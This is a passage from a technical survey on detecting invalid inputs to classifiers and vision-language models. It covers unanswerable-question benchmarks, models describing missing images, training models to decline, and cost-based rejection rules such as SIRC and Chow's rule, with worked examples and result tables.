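| PT-Hard | an attribute changes, or "left" becomes "right" | 5,963 |

Miyai and colleagues (2024) introduced *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, which tests models on multiple-choice questions with one of three faults: the right answer is missing from the options, the options don't fit the question, or the image doesn't fit the question. If the question asks for the color of a red bus in a photograph, the options might be "blue" and "green" in the first case and "two" and "three" in the second. In the third, the photograph might show a bowl of soup instead. In the first two cases, the image is enough to answer the question, and only the options make the input invalid. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the mismatched images come from shuffling the image-question pairs within a benchmark, so some may be as easy to notice as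 random pairs.

### Unfamiliar questions and unanswerable ones

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection in Visual Question Answering* (Shi and Lee, 2024) compares 28 combinations of models and scores. It treats VQAv2 as in-distribution and takes out-of-distribution (OOD) questions from other collections. GQA has similar photographs but computer-generated questions, CLEVR has rendered geometric shapes, and another collection has cartoons. In QRPE, the set by Mahendru and colleagues, the image lacks something the question assumes. The table gives the AUROC for four scores, three of which use the vision-language model X-VLM.

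| Score | VizWiz | GQA | CLEVR | Cartoons | QRPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis distance, image only | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the question, given the image | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Attention | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The third score comes from a network trained to generate questions about photographs. It is the average probability that this network assigns to the words of the actual question. The attention score measures how strongly the model's attention is concentrated on single words or image regions.

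The last two scores have the best averages, and the MSP has one of the worst. But the order reverses on QRPE, the only column in which every OOD question is unanswerable. The MSP did best there, with an AUROC of up to 0.74 for another model. A distance computed from the image alone can't reveal a mismatch between the image and the question.

Questions about cartoons or shapes usually have right answers, so a detector with an AUROC of 1.00 on them would reject valid inputs. Rejecting them may help X-VLM, which answered 78% of VQAv2 questions correctly but only 33% of CLEVR questions. It would make a system trained on CLEVR much less useful, since such a system can answer 99.8% of CLEVR questions.

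Shi and Lee found that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is often high for questions with few plausible answers, such as whether a keyboard is beside a mug. A false premise may therefore be harder to detect in a yes-or-no question than in a question about an object's height.

### Training on random pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could learn to reject unanswerable questions without human-labeled examples. They paired training images with questions about other images and labeled the pairs unanswerable. Of the 100 pairs they checked, 77 were unanswerable, so the method takes little effort but mislabels many pairs.

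Their models estimate a separate probability for each possible answer, and these probabilities needn't sum to one. For a random pair, the training target is zero for every answer. In use, the system rejects a question if no answer's probability exceeds a threshold.

Two additions were meant to help with subtler mismatches. One replaces some of the objects detected in an image with objects from another image. If a quarter of the original objects remain, the target for the right answer falls from 1 to 0.25. The other multiplies the probabilities from several models, so an answer keeps a high probability only if every model gives it a high probability. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.18.

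The next table shows results for LXMERT, a 2019 vision-language model. The measure is the area under a curve that plots correctly answered valid questions against false accepts. The area can't exceed the model's accuracy on valid questions, which was about 60% before this training. Rejecting at random would give about 30%.

| Method | CLIP-Easy | CLIP-Hard | PT-Easy | PT-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
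| MSP | 42.4 | 42.6 | 47.3 | 38.1 |
| Energy | 38.8 | 42.1 | 47.0 | 37.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57.7 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 39.3 |
| Comparing the question with a caption | 60.4 | 41.3 | 53.1 | 33.2 |
| Training on random pairs | 60.5 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 42.5 |
| Random pairs, mixed objects and several models | 61.0 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 43.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-hoc scores don't improve on the MSP, but the Mahalanobis distance raised LXMERT's average from 42.6 to 47.8. It didn't improve on the MSP for the other two models they compared. Training on random pairs worked better than either score for all three models. It helped most on CLIP-Easy, where questions and images are as unrelated as in most random pairs, and least on PT-Hard, where a single attribute or direction is wrong. Using only the random pairs with high CLIP similarity gave worse results on average than using all of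 them.

Even the MSP lets a system reject some of these questions, but at the threshold that keeps 95% of LXMERT's correct answers, the system still accepts 62% of the PT-Easy questions and 85% of the PT-Hard ones. People also found the two hard subsets more difficult, but they did much better on them than the best models did.

*CLIP-UP* (2025) uses CLIP to help newer vision-language models detect unanswerable questions. This gives it an obvious advantage on RGQA's CLIP-Easy subset, which was built using CLIP, so the study repeated its comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on only PT-Easy and PT-Hard. CLIP-UP still did better for every model except InternVL3-1B, the smallest of those named.

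### Pictures too noisy to classify

Wang and Nalisnick, who had models return "unknown" for pictures outside ten classes, also added increasing amounts of noise to pictures of known classes. Llama 3.2 11B called a noisy picture of a cat a dog when it wasn't given permission to reject, but returned "unknown" when it was. Larger models often declined even without permission.

As the noise increased, models allowed to reject pictures rejected more of them, and their accuracy on the rest was much higher than that of models without this permission. Wang and Nalisnick also had a model describe the same picture several times. The descriptions varied more for noisy pictures than for clear ones, so a builder can use this variation to estimate uncertainty without labeled examples. Like the instruction to reject, this method failed on galaxies. The descriptions hardly varied for a galaxy whose spiral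 arms human annotators disagreed about.

### Descriptions of pictures that don't exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (March 2026) tested 2025 versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude on 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to license plates. They sent each question without an image or further instructions. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without indicating any uncertainty or that the image was missing, although a missing image should be easier to notice than a noisy one.

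Models often gave very specific answers about missing images. Gemini 3 Pro reported the Texas license plate BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 said kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, and diseases outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. GPT-5 reported nothing wrong in a missing chest X-ray, an answer that could also harm a patient whose image failed to upload.

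The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models answered 90% to 100% of the questions. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than through their developer APIs, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment raised the rate in the apps to a similar level. That line was false, so the test combined a missing image with a misleading claim about it. Software that adds such a line automatically could create the same situation if an upload fails.

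The results also depend on the scoring. GPT-5 checked only whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every other response counted as a mirage, even if it didn't describe an image. A response that invented a description but hedged it would have counted as correct behavior.

### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks. Four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks. These percentages overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. For example, the VQA-RAD questions in this test are all yes-or-no, so random guessing gets about half of them right. A model that gets 70% right with the images would therefore keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing.

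The study also reports that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them, but its own counts don't support this for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, the model answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and scored 69% with them, a gain of 37 points. On the medical test MedXpertQA, it scored 38% without images and gained 40 points with them.

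A small language model that can't process images provides stronger evidence that answers can be predicted from the questions alone. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, after removing the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it did better than the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists hadn't studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, so the comparison shows how predictable the answers are but barely measures skill in reading X-rays.

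Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. This lowered its accuracy on all three benchmarks where they tried it. They infer that a model acting as if it had an image uses cues that it ignores when guessing. This is possible, but the new instruction also asked the model to explain its choice, and the rest of the prompt still told it to use the image. Either could have affected the score.

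B-Clean removes from a benchmark every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. Lucky guesses explain part of the loss, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right 49% of the time. The procedure also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. GPT-5.1 scored 15% on what was left of MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score 0%, because B-Clean has removed every question it guessed correctly.

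### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues attribute mirages to the lack of invalid images in training, so their method, TIDE, adds them. Each training question appears four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain, and an image from another domain. For a question about a chest X-ray, the last two might be another patient's X-ray and a scanned invoice. The model learns to answer the version with the right image and decline the other three.

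An extra first stage trains the connection between the image network and the language model so that a question matches its own image better than other images. On its own, this stage raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45% to 73%. The second stage alone lowered the rate to 6% on the questions used for development, so the first stage may not be necessary.

Ahmed and colleagues applied both stages to ten models, some several times with different random seeds, for a total of 15 training runs. In every run, the mirage rate on invalid images fell. The rates ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% after. Their judge, GPT-5.5, read a caption of the image that the model had received, so it could accept a response that correctly described the wrong image. A judge like the one in *Mirage* would count that response as a mirage. With that kind of judge, the rates before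 training were 70% to 98%, but the two kinds of judge gave almost the same rates after training. Human labels suggest that both judges count too many mirages.

Wrong images from the same domain remained the hardest to reject. Averaged over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell from 74% to 0.4% on black images and from 24% to 3.5% on images from another domain, but only from 38% to 24% on images from the same domain. A model can reject a black image without reading the question, but to reject another patient's X-ray, it has to notice that a particular finding isn't there.

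The next table shows how the kinds of images used in training affect a single Qwen2.5-VL-7B model without the extra stage. Training always included right images. False abstention is the share of valid images for which the model declines to answer.

| Invalid images in training | Mirages: black | Mirages: same domain | Mirages: other domain | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model, no further training | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
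| black | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| same domain | 62% | 25% | 5% | 11% |
| other domain | 68% | 48% | 8% | 3% |
| same and other domain | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| all three | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

Training on wrong images from the same domain also taught the model to reject most images from other domains. Training on images from other domains was less effective at teaching it to reject wrong images from the same domain. The wrong images don't need to be carefully chosen, since replacing both kinds of wrong image with random training images gave almost the same mirage rate. When the model learned instead to decline unanswerable questions about the right image, its overall mirage rate rose from 45% to 77%.

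### The cost of declining

The improvement came with false abstention, in which models decline valid questions. The false abstention rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four full runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in their random seed. The runs with the fewest mirages declined the most valid questions. One run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but it declined 44% of valid questions, and its accuracy on valid questions fell from 53% to 36%.

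Much of this variation seems to come from how readily each model declines to answer. When Ahmed and colleagues made the word that begins a refusal less likely in one Qwen run, false abstention on the development questions fell from 29% to 10%, while mirages rose from 6% to 10%.

A separate detector could reduce mirages about as much as training did, but it left fewer correct answers. Ahmed and colleagues placed a detector based on SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, in front of the original Qwen model. At a mirage rate of 6%, this system answered 38% of valid questions correctly, compared with 45% for the trained model and 55% for the original model with no detector. A detector can only discard the model's answers, not improve them as training can. Asking the original model to abstain when necessary gave a mirage rate of 7% but a false abstention rate of 38%.

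The training carried over to some new inputs. When Ahmed and colleagues left one domain out of training and tested on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, close to the 8.5% for the full recipe. On the MMStar benchmark, mirages fell from 38% to 5% with almost no change in accuracy. The model also declined more often as valid images became blurrier, up to 63% of the time, although it had seen no deliberately blurred images in training. But it did no better than before on HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on what a valid image shows.

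### Mirages with the right image in view

A model may also ignore an image it has been given, and its response may not reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the activations of Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

To collect labeled examples, the researchers ran each question with and without its image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labeled the response with the image as a mirage. If the model's response without the image was that it couldn't tell, they labeled the response with the image as genuine. These labels are only a proxy, because a model that examines a photograph of a yellow banana will give the same answer as one that guesses.

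To make the wording less informative, Ben-Levi and colleagues used rephrasings of the same question, only some of which led to a mirage. They then used a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of response apart from the activations. It was right 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 65% and 52%, so the activations contained somewhat more information than the text.

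Accuracy rose to 92% and 77% when the classifier used the difference between the activations with and without the image. But the classifier may partly be recovering the rule that produced the labels, because those labels depend on how much the response changes when the image is removed.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, and in the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the classifiers generally worked best on VQA-RAD, where 98% of the questions that led to mirages seemed to require the image, compared with 58% and 50% on two other benchmarks. But training separate classifiers on questions that did and didn't seem to require the image didn't improve accuracy. They call the distinction a hypothesis, and testing it would require changing the activations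 to see whether the mirages change too.

A detector based on a model's activations was less effective than training the model to decline. Ahmed and colleagues used the detector's published code to filter the answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The filtered system had a mirage rate of 13%, compared with 6% for the trained model, and answered 39% of valid questions correctly, compared with 51%.

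## Does a better detector make an image classifier more reliable?

Suppose an image classifier receives 900 valid images, of which it labels 810 correctly, and 100 invalid ones. Its builder can choose between two detectors:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid images rejected (of 100) | 60 | 90 |
| Misclassified valid images rejected (of 90) | 50 | 5 |
| Correctly classified images rejected (of 810) | 40 | 45 |
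| Wrong answers among accepted images | 80 of 850 (9.4%) | 95 of 860 (11.0%) |

B is better at detecting invalid images. It catches 30 more of them than A does, and it rejects only 50 valid images, compared with A's 90. But users get more wrong answers and five fewer right answers with B. The classifier would have got more than half of A's rejected valid images wrong, so rejecting those doesn't reduce the number of right answers.

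If there are 500 invalid images and each detector catches the same share of them as before, A accepts 200 and B accepts 50. Then 23.8% of the answers are wrong with A (240 of 1,010) and 15.0% with B (135 of 900). The two error rates are equal at about 152 invalid images, or one input in seven. The AUROC for separating valid from invalid images doesn't depend on how many of each there are, so it can't show which detector suits a particular system.

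### Testing detectors on wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues argue that a detector's purpose is to stop wrong answers, so researchers should test how well it does this. A model's scope is the set of inputs for which its answer, *f*(*x*), equals the right answer, Ω(*x*). A perfect detector accepts every input in the scope and rejects all others. OOD detection replaces the scope with the training distribution, on the assumption that the model answers correctly on inputs from that distribution.

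To find out how good a substitute this is, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using test labels that show which images are OOD. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of house numbers as valid data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained blurred, pixelated or brightened images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to make a network fail. They tested two networks on each pairing, for a total of 54 tests.

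On new classes, a perfect OOD detector never rejects a right answer, because the network can't correctly label an image from a class it wasn't trained on. But the detector accepts the network's mistakes on valid images, and these made up more than 7% of all errors in at least half of the 18 tests with new classes. The share depends on how many of the images are invalid. In the example above, a perfect OOD detector would miss 90 of 190 errors (47%) with 100 invalid images, and 90 of 590 (15%) with 500. When invalid images are rare, it could therefore miss far more than 7% of errors.

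On altered images and attacks, the perfect OOD detector missed more errors and rejected many correct answers. For example, it would reject all CIFAR-10 photographs brightened by a factor of three, although the network still classified 55% of them correctly.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, including the MSP, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance. The results depended on whether the detectors had to find OOD images or wrong answers. For instance, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of wrong answers but not the largest share of OOD images. This detector rejects an image if its features fall outside the boxes that enclose the features of the training images.

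If a detector aimed at the model's scope learns from the training images what a safe input looks like, it should use only the images that the model classifies correctly. There may be very few misclassified images, such as 127 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for one network, but they tend to be outliers that make the boxes much larger. When Guérin and colleagues left them out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%. Its precision fell slightly but still rounded to 68%.

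Even when detectors are tested on wrong answers, testers must still choose which images to use. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images, and the example of detectors A and B shows that the number of OOD images can determine which detector scores better. Some builders also need to find invalid images in particular. Adding new classes to a classifier, for example, requires pictures of things outside its existing classes, and a list of its likely mistakes would mix these with difficult pictures from existing classes, such as badly lit photos of dogs.

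### Separate fields with the same goal

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to obtain a confidence score: measuring the model's uncertainty, training a separate scoring function, or checking whether the input fits the training distribution. Researchers who use any of these say they want to detect a classifier's failures in real use. Jaeger and colleagues find it curious that researchers with this shared aim work in largely separate fields, each with its own way of evaluating methods.

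In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt et al. (2022) found that better OOD detection does not necessarily mean better detection of misclassified images. None of the confidence scores they tested consistently beat a simple softmax baseline at finding them. According to Li, Sha and colleagues, Jaeger and colleagues also showed that better OOD detection does not necessarily improve failure detection.

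Xia and Bouganis explain how a detector can improve on OOD tests while making the system worse. They divide inputs into correctly classified images, misclassified images and OOD images. A reliable system should accept only the correctly classified images, but an OOD test also counts accepting misclassified ones as correct. A detector can therefore improve its test result by giving misclassified images higher scores.

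Xia and Bouganis tested the energy score on a ResNet-50 they had trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using pictures from iNaturalist as the OOD images. Energy separated valid from OOD images better than the MSP did, but it was no better at separating correctly classified images from OOD ones. Its advantage came from giving misclassified images scores closer to those of correctly classified images than the MSP did. It was worse than the MSP at telling right from wrong answers on valid images, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.90.

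Xia and Bouganis had expected a result like this. Training fits the softmax probabilities to the chance that each label is right, so a score based on them should predict mistakes well. Energy and distance scores use information that the softmax discards, which can help identify an unfamiliar image but is less useful for judging whether the label is right.

### SIRC: confidence with a second score

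Their remedy, SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), keeps the softmax score and lets a second score change it only when the second score is unusually low. With the MSP as the main score *S*₁ and a second score *S*₂ that tends to be lower for OOD images, the combined score is

*C* = −(1 − *S*₁) · (1 + exp(−*b*(*S*₂ − *a*)))

The second score, *S*₂, can be the negative length of the ViM residual, the part of the feature vector outside the usual directions. Xia and Bouganis set *a* to three standard deviations below the average *S*₂ of valid images and *b* to one divided by that standard deviation, so the method needs no OOD images.

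For an image with an MSP of 0.9 and an average second score, the second factor is 1.05 and *C* is −0.105. If the second score is three standard deviations below average, the factor is 2. At five standard deviations below, the factor is 8.4 and *C* falls to −0.84, the same as for an image with an MSP of 0.20 and an average second score. For most valid images the factor is close to 1, so SIRC ranks them in almost the same order as the MSP does.

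The table shows results for the same ResNet-50, averaged over five training runs. Each threshold keeps 95% of correctly classified images. The last column is an average over nine OOD sets. Entropy, an alternative to the MSP, measures how widely the softmax probabilities are spread over the classes.

| Score | Misclassified images accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52% | 43% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% |
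| ViM | 78% | 38% |
| SIRC with MSP and residual | 52% | 35% |
| SIRC with entropy and residual | 54% | 30% |

The network misclassified 19% of valid images. At the rates in the table, energy would accept fewer wrong answers than the MSP only if the system received more than about 420 OOD images for every 1,000 valid ones. SIRC with the MSP and residual accepts about as few misclassified images as the MSP and about as few OOD images as energy.

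SIRC also limits the damage when the second score is useless. The residual alone accepted 99.6% of frames from colonoscopy videos, but SIRC accepted only 27%, about the same as the MSP. ViM, which adds the energy score and the residual, accepted 45% of these frames, compared with 14% for energy alone. But ViM did better on random noise images, accepting 0.3%, compared with 11% for SIRC and 57% for the MSP.

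Xia and Bouganis found that the best method depended on the share of OOD images and on how much accepting one counted relative to a mistake on a valid image. The MSP was best when mistakes on valid images made up most of the risk. Energy and ViM beat it on images very unlike ImageNet when OOD images contributed enough of the risk, but did worse than the MSP on more similar images at every setting. SIRC with entropy and the residual beat the MSP most consistently. A developer can decide how much each kind of error matters but usually knows little about how many OOD images will arrive.

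### When is an answer worth giving?

SIRC's formula is a practical choice, and it isn't derived from the costs of errors and rejections. One can derive a rule from these costs, starting with a system that receives only valid images. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs *c*, and a right answer costs nothing. If the top label has a probability *m* of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *m*. The system should answer when this is less than the cost of rejecting:

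1 − *m* < *c*, or equivalently *m* > 1 − *c*

This is Chow's rule. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a rejection, *c* is 0.1 and the system should answer when *m* is above 90%. Detection with the MSP follows this rule if the softmax probabilities are accurate. Arora and colleagues' rule for language models is the same but uses rewards instead of costs, so the model should answer if its chance of success exceeds the reward for declining.

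If some images are invalid, *m* is no longer the chance that the answer is right. That chance is *vm*, where *v* is the probability that the image is valid and *m* is the probability that the label is right if so. When errors on valid and invalid images cost the same, the system should answer if *vm* > 1 − *c*. By Bayes' theorem,

*v* = 1/(1 + *kr*),

where *k* is the number of invalid images per valid one and *r* = *P*_out(*x*)/*P*_in(*x*) measures how much more common the image is among invalid images than among valid ones.

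For example, suppose *m* is 0.95, *r* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.1. If a tenth of all images are invalid, *v* is 0.989 and *vm* is 0.94, so the system should answer. If half of them are invalid, *v* falls to 0.91 and *vm* to 0.86, so the system should reject the same image. As with detectors A and B, the right decision depends on the proportion of invalid images.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a more general rule that allows the costs to differ. Rejecting a valid image costs *c*_in, accepting an invalid one costs *c*_out, and a wrong answer to a valid image costs 1 − *c*_in − *c*_out. For each image, one compares the expected cost of accepting it with that of rejecting it and divides both by *P*_in(*x*). The system should reject the image if

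(1 − *c*_in − *c*_out) · (1 − *m*) + *c*_out · *P*_out(*x*)/*P*_in(*x*) > *c*_in

If *c*_out is zero, this is Chow's rule with different constants. If *c*_in and *c*_out add up to 1, mistakes on valid images don't count and only the density ratio matters, as in pure OOD detection. Otherwise, the rule works like the MSP with a threshold that changes from image to image. With *c*_in = 0.1 and *c*_out = 0.2, an image that can't be invalid needs an MSP of at least 86% to be accepted, and one with a density ratio of 0.25 needs 93%. If the ratio is above 0.5, the system should reject the image however confident the classifier is.

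A fixed threshold on the MSP can't do this, because the softmax contains no information about unknown classes. Suppose a classifier knows only dogs and cats, and a picture has a 70% chance of showing a fox, 29% of showing a dog and 1% of showing a cat. A perfectly trained softmax covers only the known classes, so it gives "dog" a probability of 0.29/0.30, or 97%. A second picture, which certainly shows a dog or a cat and has an 80% chance of showing a dog, gets only 80%. Any threshold that accepts the second picture therefore also accepts the first, which probably shows a fox. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for any fixed threshold on the MSP, there are cases in which it gives a different decision from the optimal rule.

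### Estimating the missing term

The optimal rule requires the density ratio, which is unknown. A plug-in estimator replaces the unknown quantities in such a formula with estimates, and Narasimhan and colleagues propose two ways to get these estimates.

The simpler one needs only valid training images. It uses the MSP for *m* and an existing OOD score in place of *P*_in(*x*)/*P*_out(*x*). Narasimhan and colleagues prove that it performs nearly as well as the optimal rule if both estimates are accurate. This offers limited reassurance, because scores such as the residual don't estimate a density ratio, even if they tend to rise and fall with it.

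The other method trains an additional output to distinguish valid images from a "wild" mixture of valid and invalid images, such as those a system receives in use. This output estimates *R* = *P*_mix(*x*)/*P*_in(*x*). If a share π of the mixture is valid, the ratio the formula needs is

*P*_out(*x*)/*P*_in(*x*) = (*R* − π)/(1 − π)

For example, it is 15 when π = 0.9 and *R* = 2.4. One can estimate π by averaging *R* over images that could not be invalid, because *P*_out is zero for them and so *R* equals π. Narasimhan and colleagues used 5% of the ordinary test images for this, which works only if no invalid image resembles them.

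SIRC also combines two scores, but it multiplies the classifier's uncertainty, 1 − *S*₁, by a factor based on the second score, whereas the optimal rule adds a separate term. When the uncertainty is close to zero, the product stays small for almost any second score. For an image with an MSP of 0.9999, the second score has to be about ten standard deviations below average before SIRC ranks the image as low as one with an MSP of 0.9 and an average second score. Narasimhan and colleagues conclude that SIRC may be suboptimal in general.

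In practice, the plug-in rule was sometimes much better than SIRC and sometimes worse. The next table shows results for a large ResNet trained on ImageNet without any OOD images. The measure is the average risk over all rejection rates, so lower is better. Half of the test images were OOD, and accepting one counted three times as much as a mistake on a valid image.

| OOD set | MSP | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual | Plug-in, feature size |
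|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Colorectal (tissue) | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.219 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.257 |
| Places | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

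With the residual as its OOD score, the plug-in rule had the lowest risk on five of the eight sets but was worse than the MSP on the other three. With the sum of the feature activations as its OOD score, it was worse than the MSP on all eight. SIRC with the residual was at most slightly worse than the MSP on any set. The plug-in rule uses an optimal formula, but its performance depends on the estimates that go into it. SIRC is less sensitive to a poor second score.

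The version that learns from a wild mixture performs better or worse depending on which invalid images the mixture contains. In tests on CIFAR-100, it had the lowest risk on five of seven OOD sets when the mixture's OOD images came from the same source as the test images. When they came from a different source, it was best in only three of ten comparisons, even though OOD images made up nine times as large a share of the mixture.

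### Two scores and two thresholds

SIRC and the plug-in rule both combine two scores into one and then apply a threshold. Li, Sha and colleagues instead keep the scores separate and accept an image only if its OOD score passes one threshold and its confidence, usually the MSP, passes another. To compare such systems with ordinary detectors, they extend two existing measures to double scoring (DS).

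One measure is the AURC, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage. It equals the average share of wrong answers among accepted images over all levels of coverage. Coverage counts only valid images. With two thresholds, several pairs of values can give the same coverage, and DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each level.

The other is F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted images with a right answer) and recall (the share of valid images that are accepted with a right answer). It simplifies to twice the number of right answers divided by the number of accepted images plus the number of valid images. With 100 invalid images, F1 is 0.880 for detector A and 0.869 for detector B, and with 500 it is 0.806 for A and 0.850 for B, so it ranks them in the same order as their error rates do. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves.

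The table shows AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for DeiT-B, a vision transformer that labels 82% of valid ImageNet images correctly. Lower is better.

| OOD score | Alone, near-OOD | Alone, far-OOD | With MSP, near-OOD | With MSP, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 241 | 98 | – | – |
| Energy | 356 | 214 | 241 | 98 |
| ViM | 300 | 140 | 232 | 82 |
| ReAct | 291 | 132 | 239 | 93 |
| *k*-th nearest neighbor | 261 | 103 | 229 | 79 |
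| Mahalanobis | 252 | 99 | 226 | 77 |
| KL matching | 249 | 93 | 230 | 83 |

Used alone, energy and ViM were much worse than the MSP. No score in the table beat the MSP on near-OOD images, and only KL matching beat it on far-OOD images. SIRC and the plug-in rule, when built on the MSP, were also slightly worse than the MSP alone, at about 245 and 102. But on CIFAR-100 with a smaller network, SIRC with the residual improved the figures from 203 to 199 and from 368 to 355.

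Using ViM as a second score alongside the MSP lowers the average risk by 4% on near-OOD images and 17% on far-OOD images. Using the Mahalanobis distance instead lowers it by 6% and 21%. Using energy barely lowers it, perhaps because energy uses the same logits as the MSP, while ViM and the Mahalanobis distance also use the features.

However, the best F1 hardly changed. With the MSP alone, it was 70.6 on near-OOD images and 79.1 on far-OOD images, while a perfect detector would reach 90 with this classifier. Adding the best second score for each raised the best F1 by only 0.2 and 0.6 points, respectively. The lower AURC must therefore come mostly from levels of coverage other than the one with the best F1. A system operating near that level would gain very little from a second score.

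The joint measures can also show which of two networks is more reliable when separate measures conflict, as they do for the CIFAR-100 networks trained with and without CutMix. With KL matching as the OOD score, the network trained without CutMix had a DS-AURC of 199 on near-OOD images and 351 on far-OOD images, compared with 247 and 391 for the network trained with it.

### Best in hindsight

In this comparison, the best pair of thresholds is always at least as good as the best single threshold on the MSP, because one possible pair sets the OOD threshold so low that it rejects nothing, leaving only the MSP. This is true even if the second score is random. Li, Sha and colleagues prove this and call it a performance guarantee, but it applies only to someone who picks the thresholds after seeing the test results.

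To simulate real use, they also ran an experiment with thresholds fixed beforehand. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and chose thresholds for the MSP and ReAct using CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD images. They then tested these thresholds with handwritten digits as the OOD images. The table gives F1, where higher is better.

| Scores | Thresholds fixed beforehand | Best thresholds in hindsight |
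|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| MSP and ReAct | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using two scores still worked best, but only by 1.1 points. The same system lost 5.9 points because its thresholds had to be chosen without seeing any digits. The thresholds chosen on the CIFAR-10 photographs rejected every image with an MSP below 0.927, while the best pair for the digits required an MSP of only 0.371.

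The experiment used one network and one pair of OOD sets, and invalid images far outnumbered valid ones. If the network was about 77% accurate, as Li, Sha and colleagues report for ordinary training, accepting every image would have given an F1 above 27.2 unless there were at least 3.7 digits for every valid image. Such a high proportion of invalid images favors a detector like B. The experiment shows that a second score can help when thresholds are fixed in advance, but not that it would help a system that receives mostly valid images.

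Another result from Li, Sha and colleagues looks like an error. With ViM as the OOD score and the MSP as the confidence score, the DS-AURC on CIFAR-100 was 198 for near-OOD images. With the roles swapped, it was 673, which they take as evidence that ViM is a poor measure of confidence. But their system accepts an image only if it passes both thresholds, so swapping the scores shouldn't change the result. Perhaps they tried only confidence thresholds between 0 and 1, which suit a probability but not ViM.

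### A better classifier instead

A builder can also make the system more reliable by improving the classifier. Li, Sha and colleagues ran the same ImageNet tests on a DINOv3 network, which labels 87% of valid images correctly. With only the MSP as its detector, its AURC was 168 on near-OOD images and 48 on far-OOD images. DeiT-B's AURC was higher, at 226 and 77, even with the best second score. Part of the improvement comes from making fewer mistakes on valid images, which OOD detectors are not meant to prevent.

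Adding ReAct as a second score had barely helped DeiT-B, but it lowered the figures for the stronger DINOv3 network from 168 and 48 to 146 and 39. Training with the SURE+ recipe lowered them further, to 145 and 32, and raised accuracy to 88.5%. These figures also use the thresholds that worked best in hindsight, so ReAct would probably help less in actual use.

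## How does declining questions change the measured performance of a QA system?

Suppose a test for a question-answering system has 100 questions, 30 of them unanswerable. System A answers every question and gets 60 right. System B declines 25 unanswerable questions and 10 answerable ones, and gets 53 right and 12 wrong. Which system looks better depends on the measure:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
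| Right answers, as a share of answerable questions | 60/70 = 85.7% | 53/70 = 75.7% |
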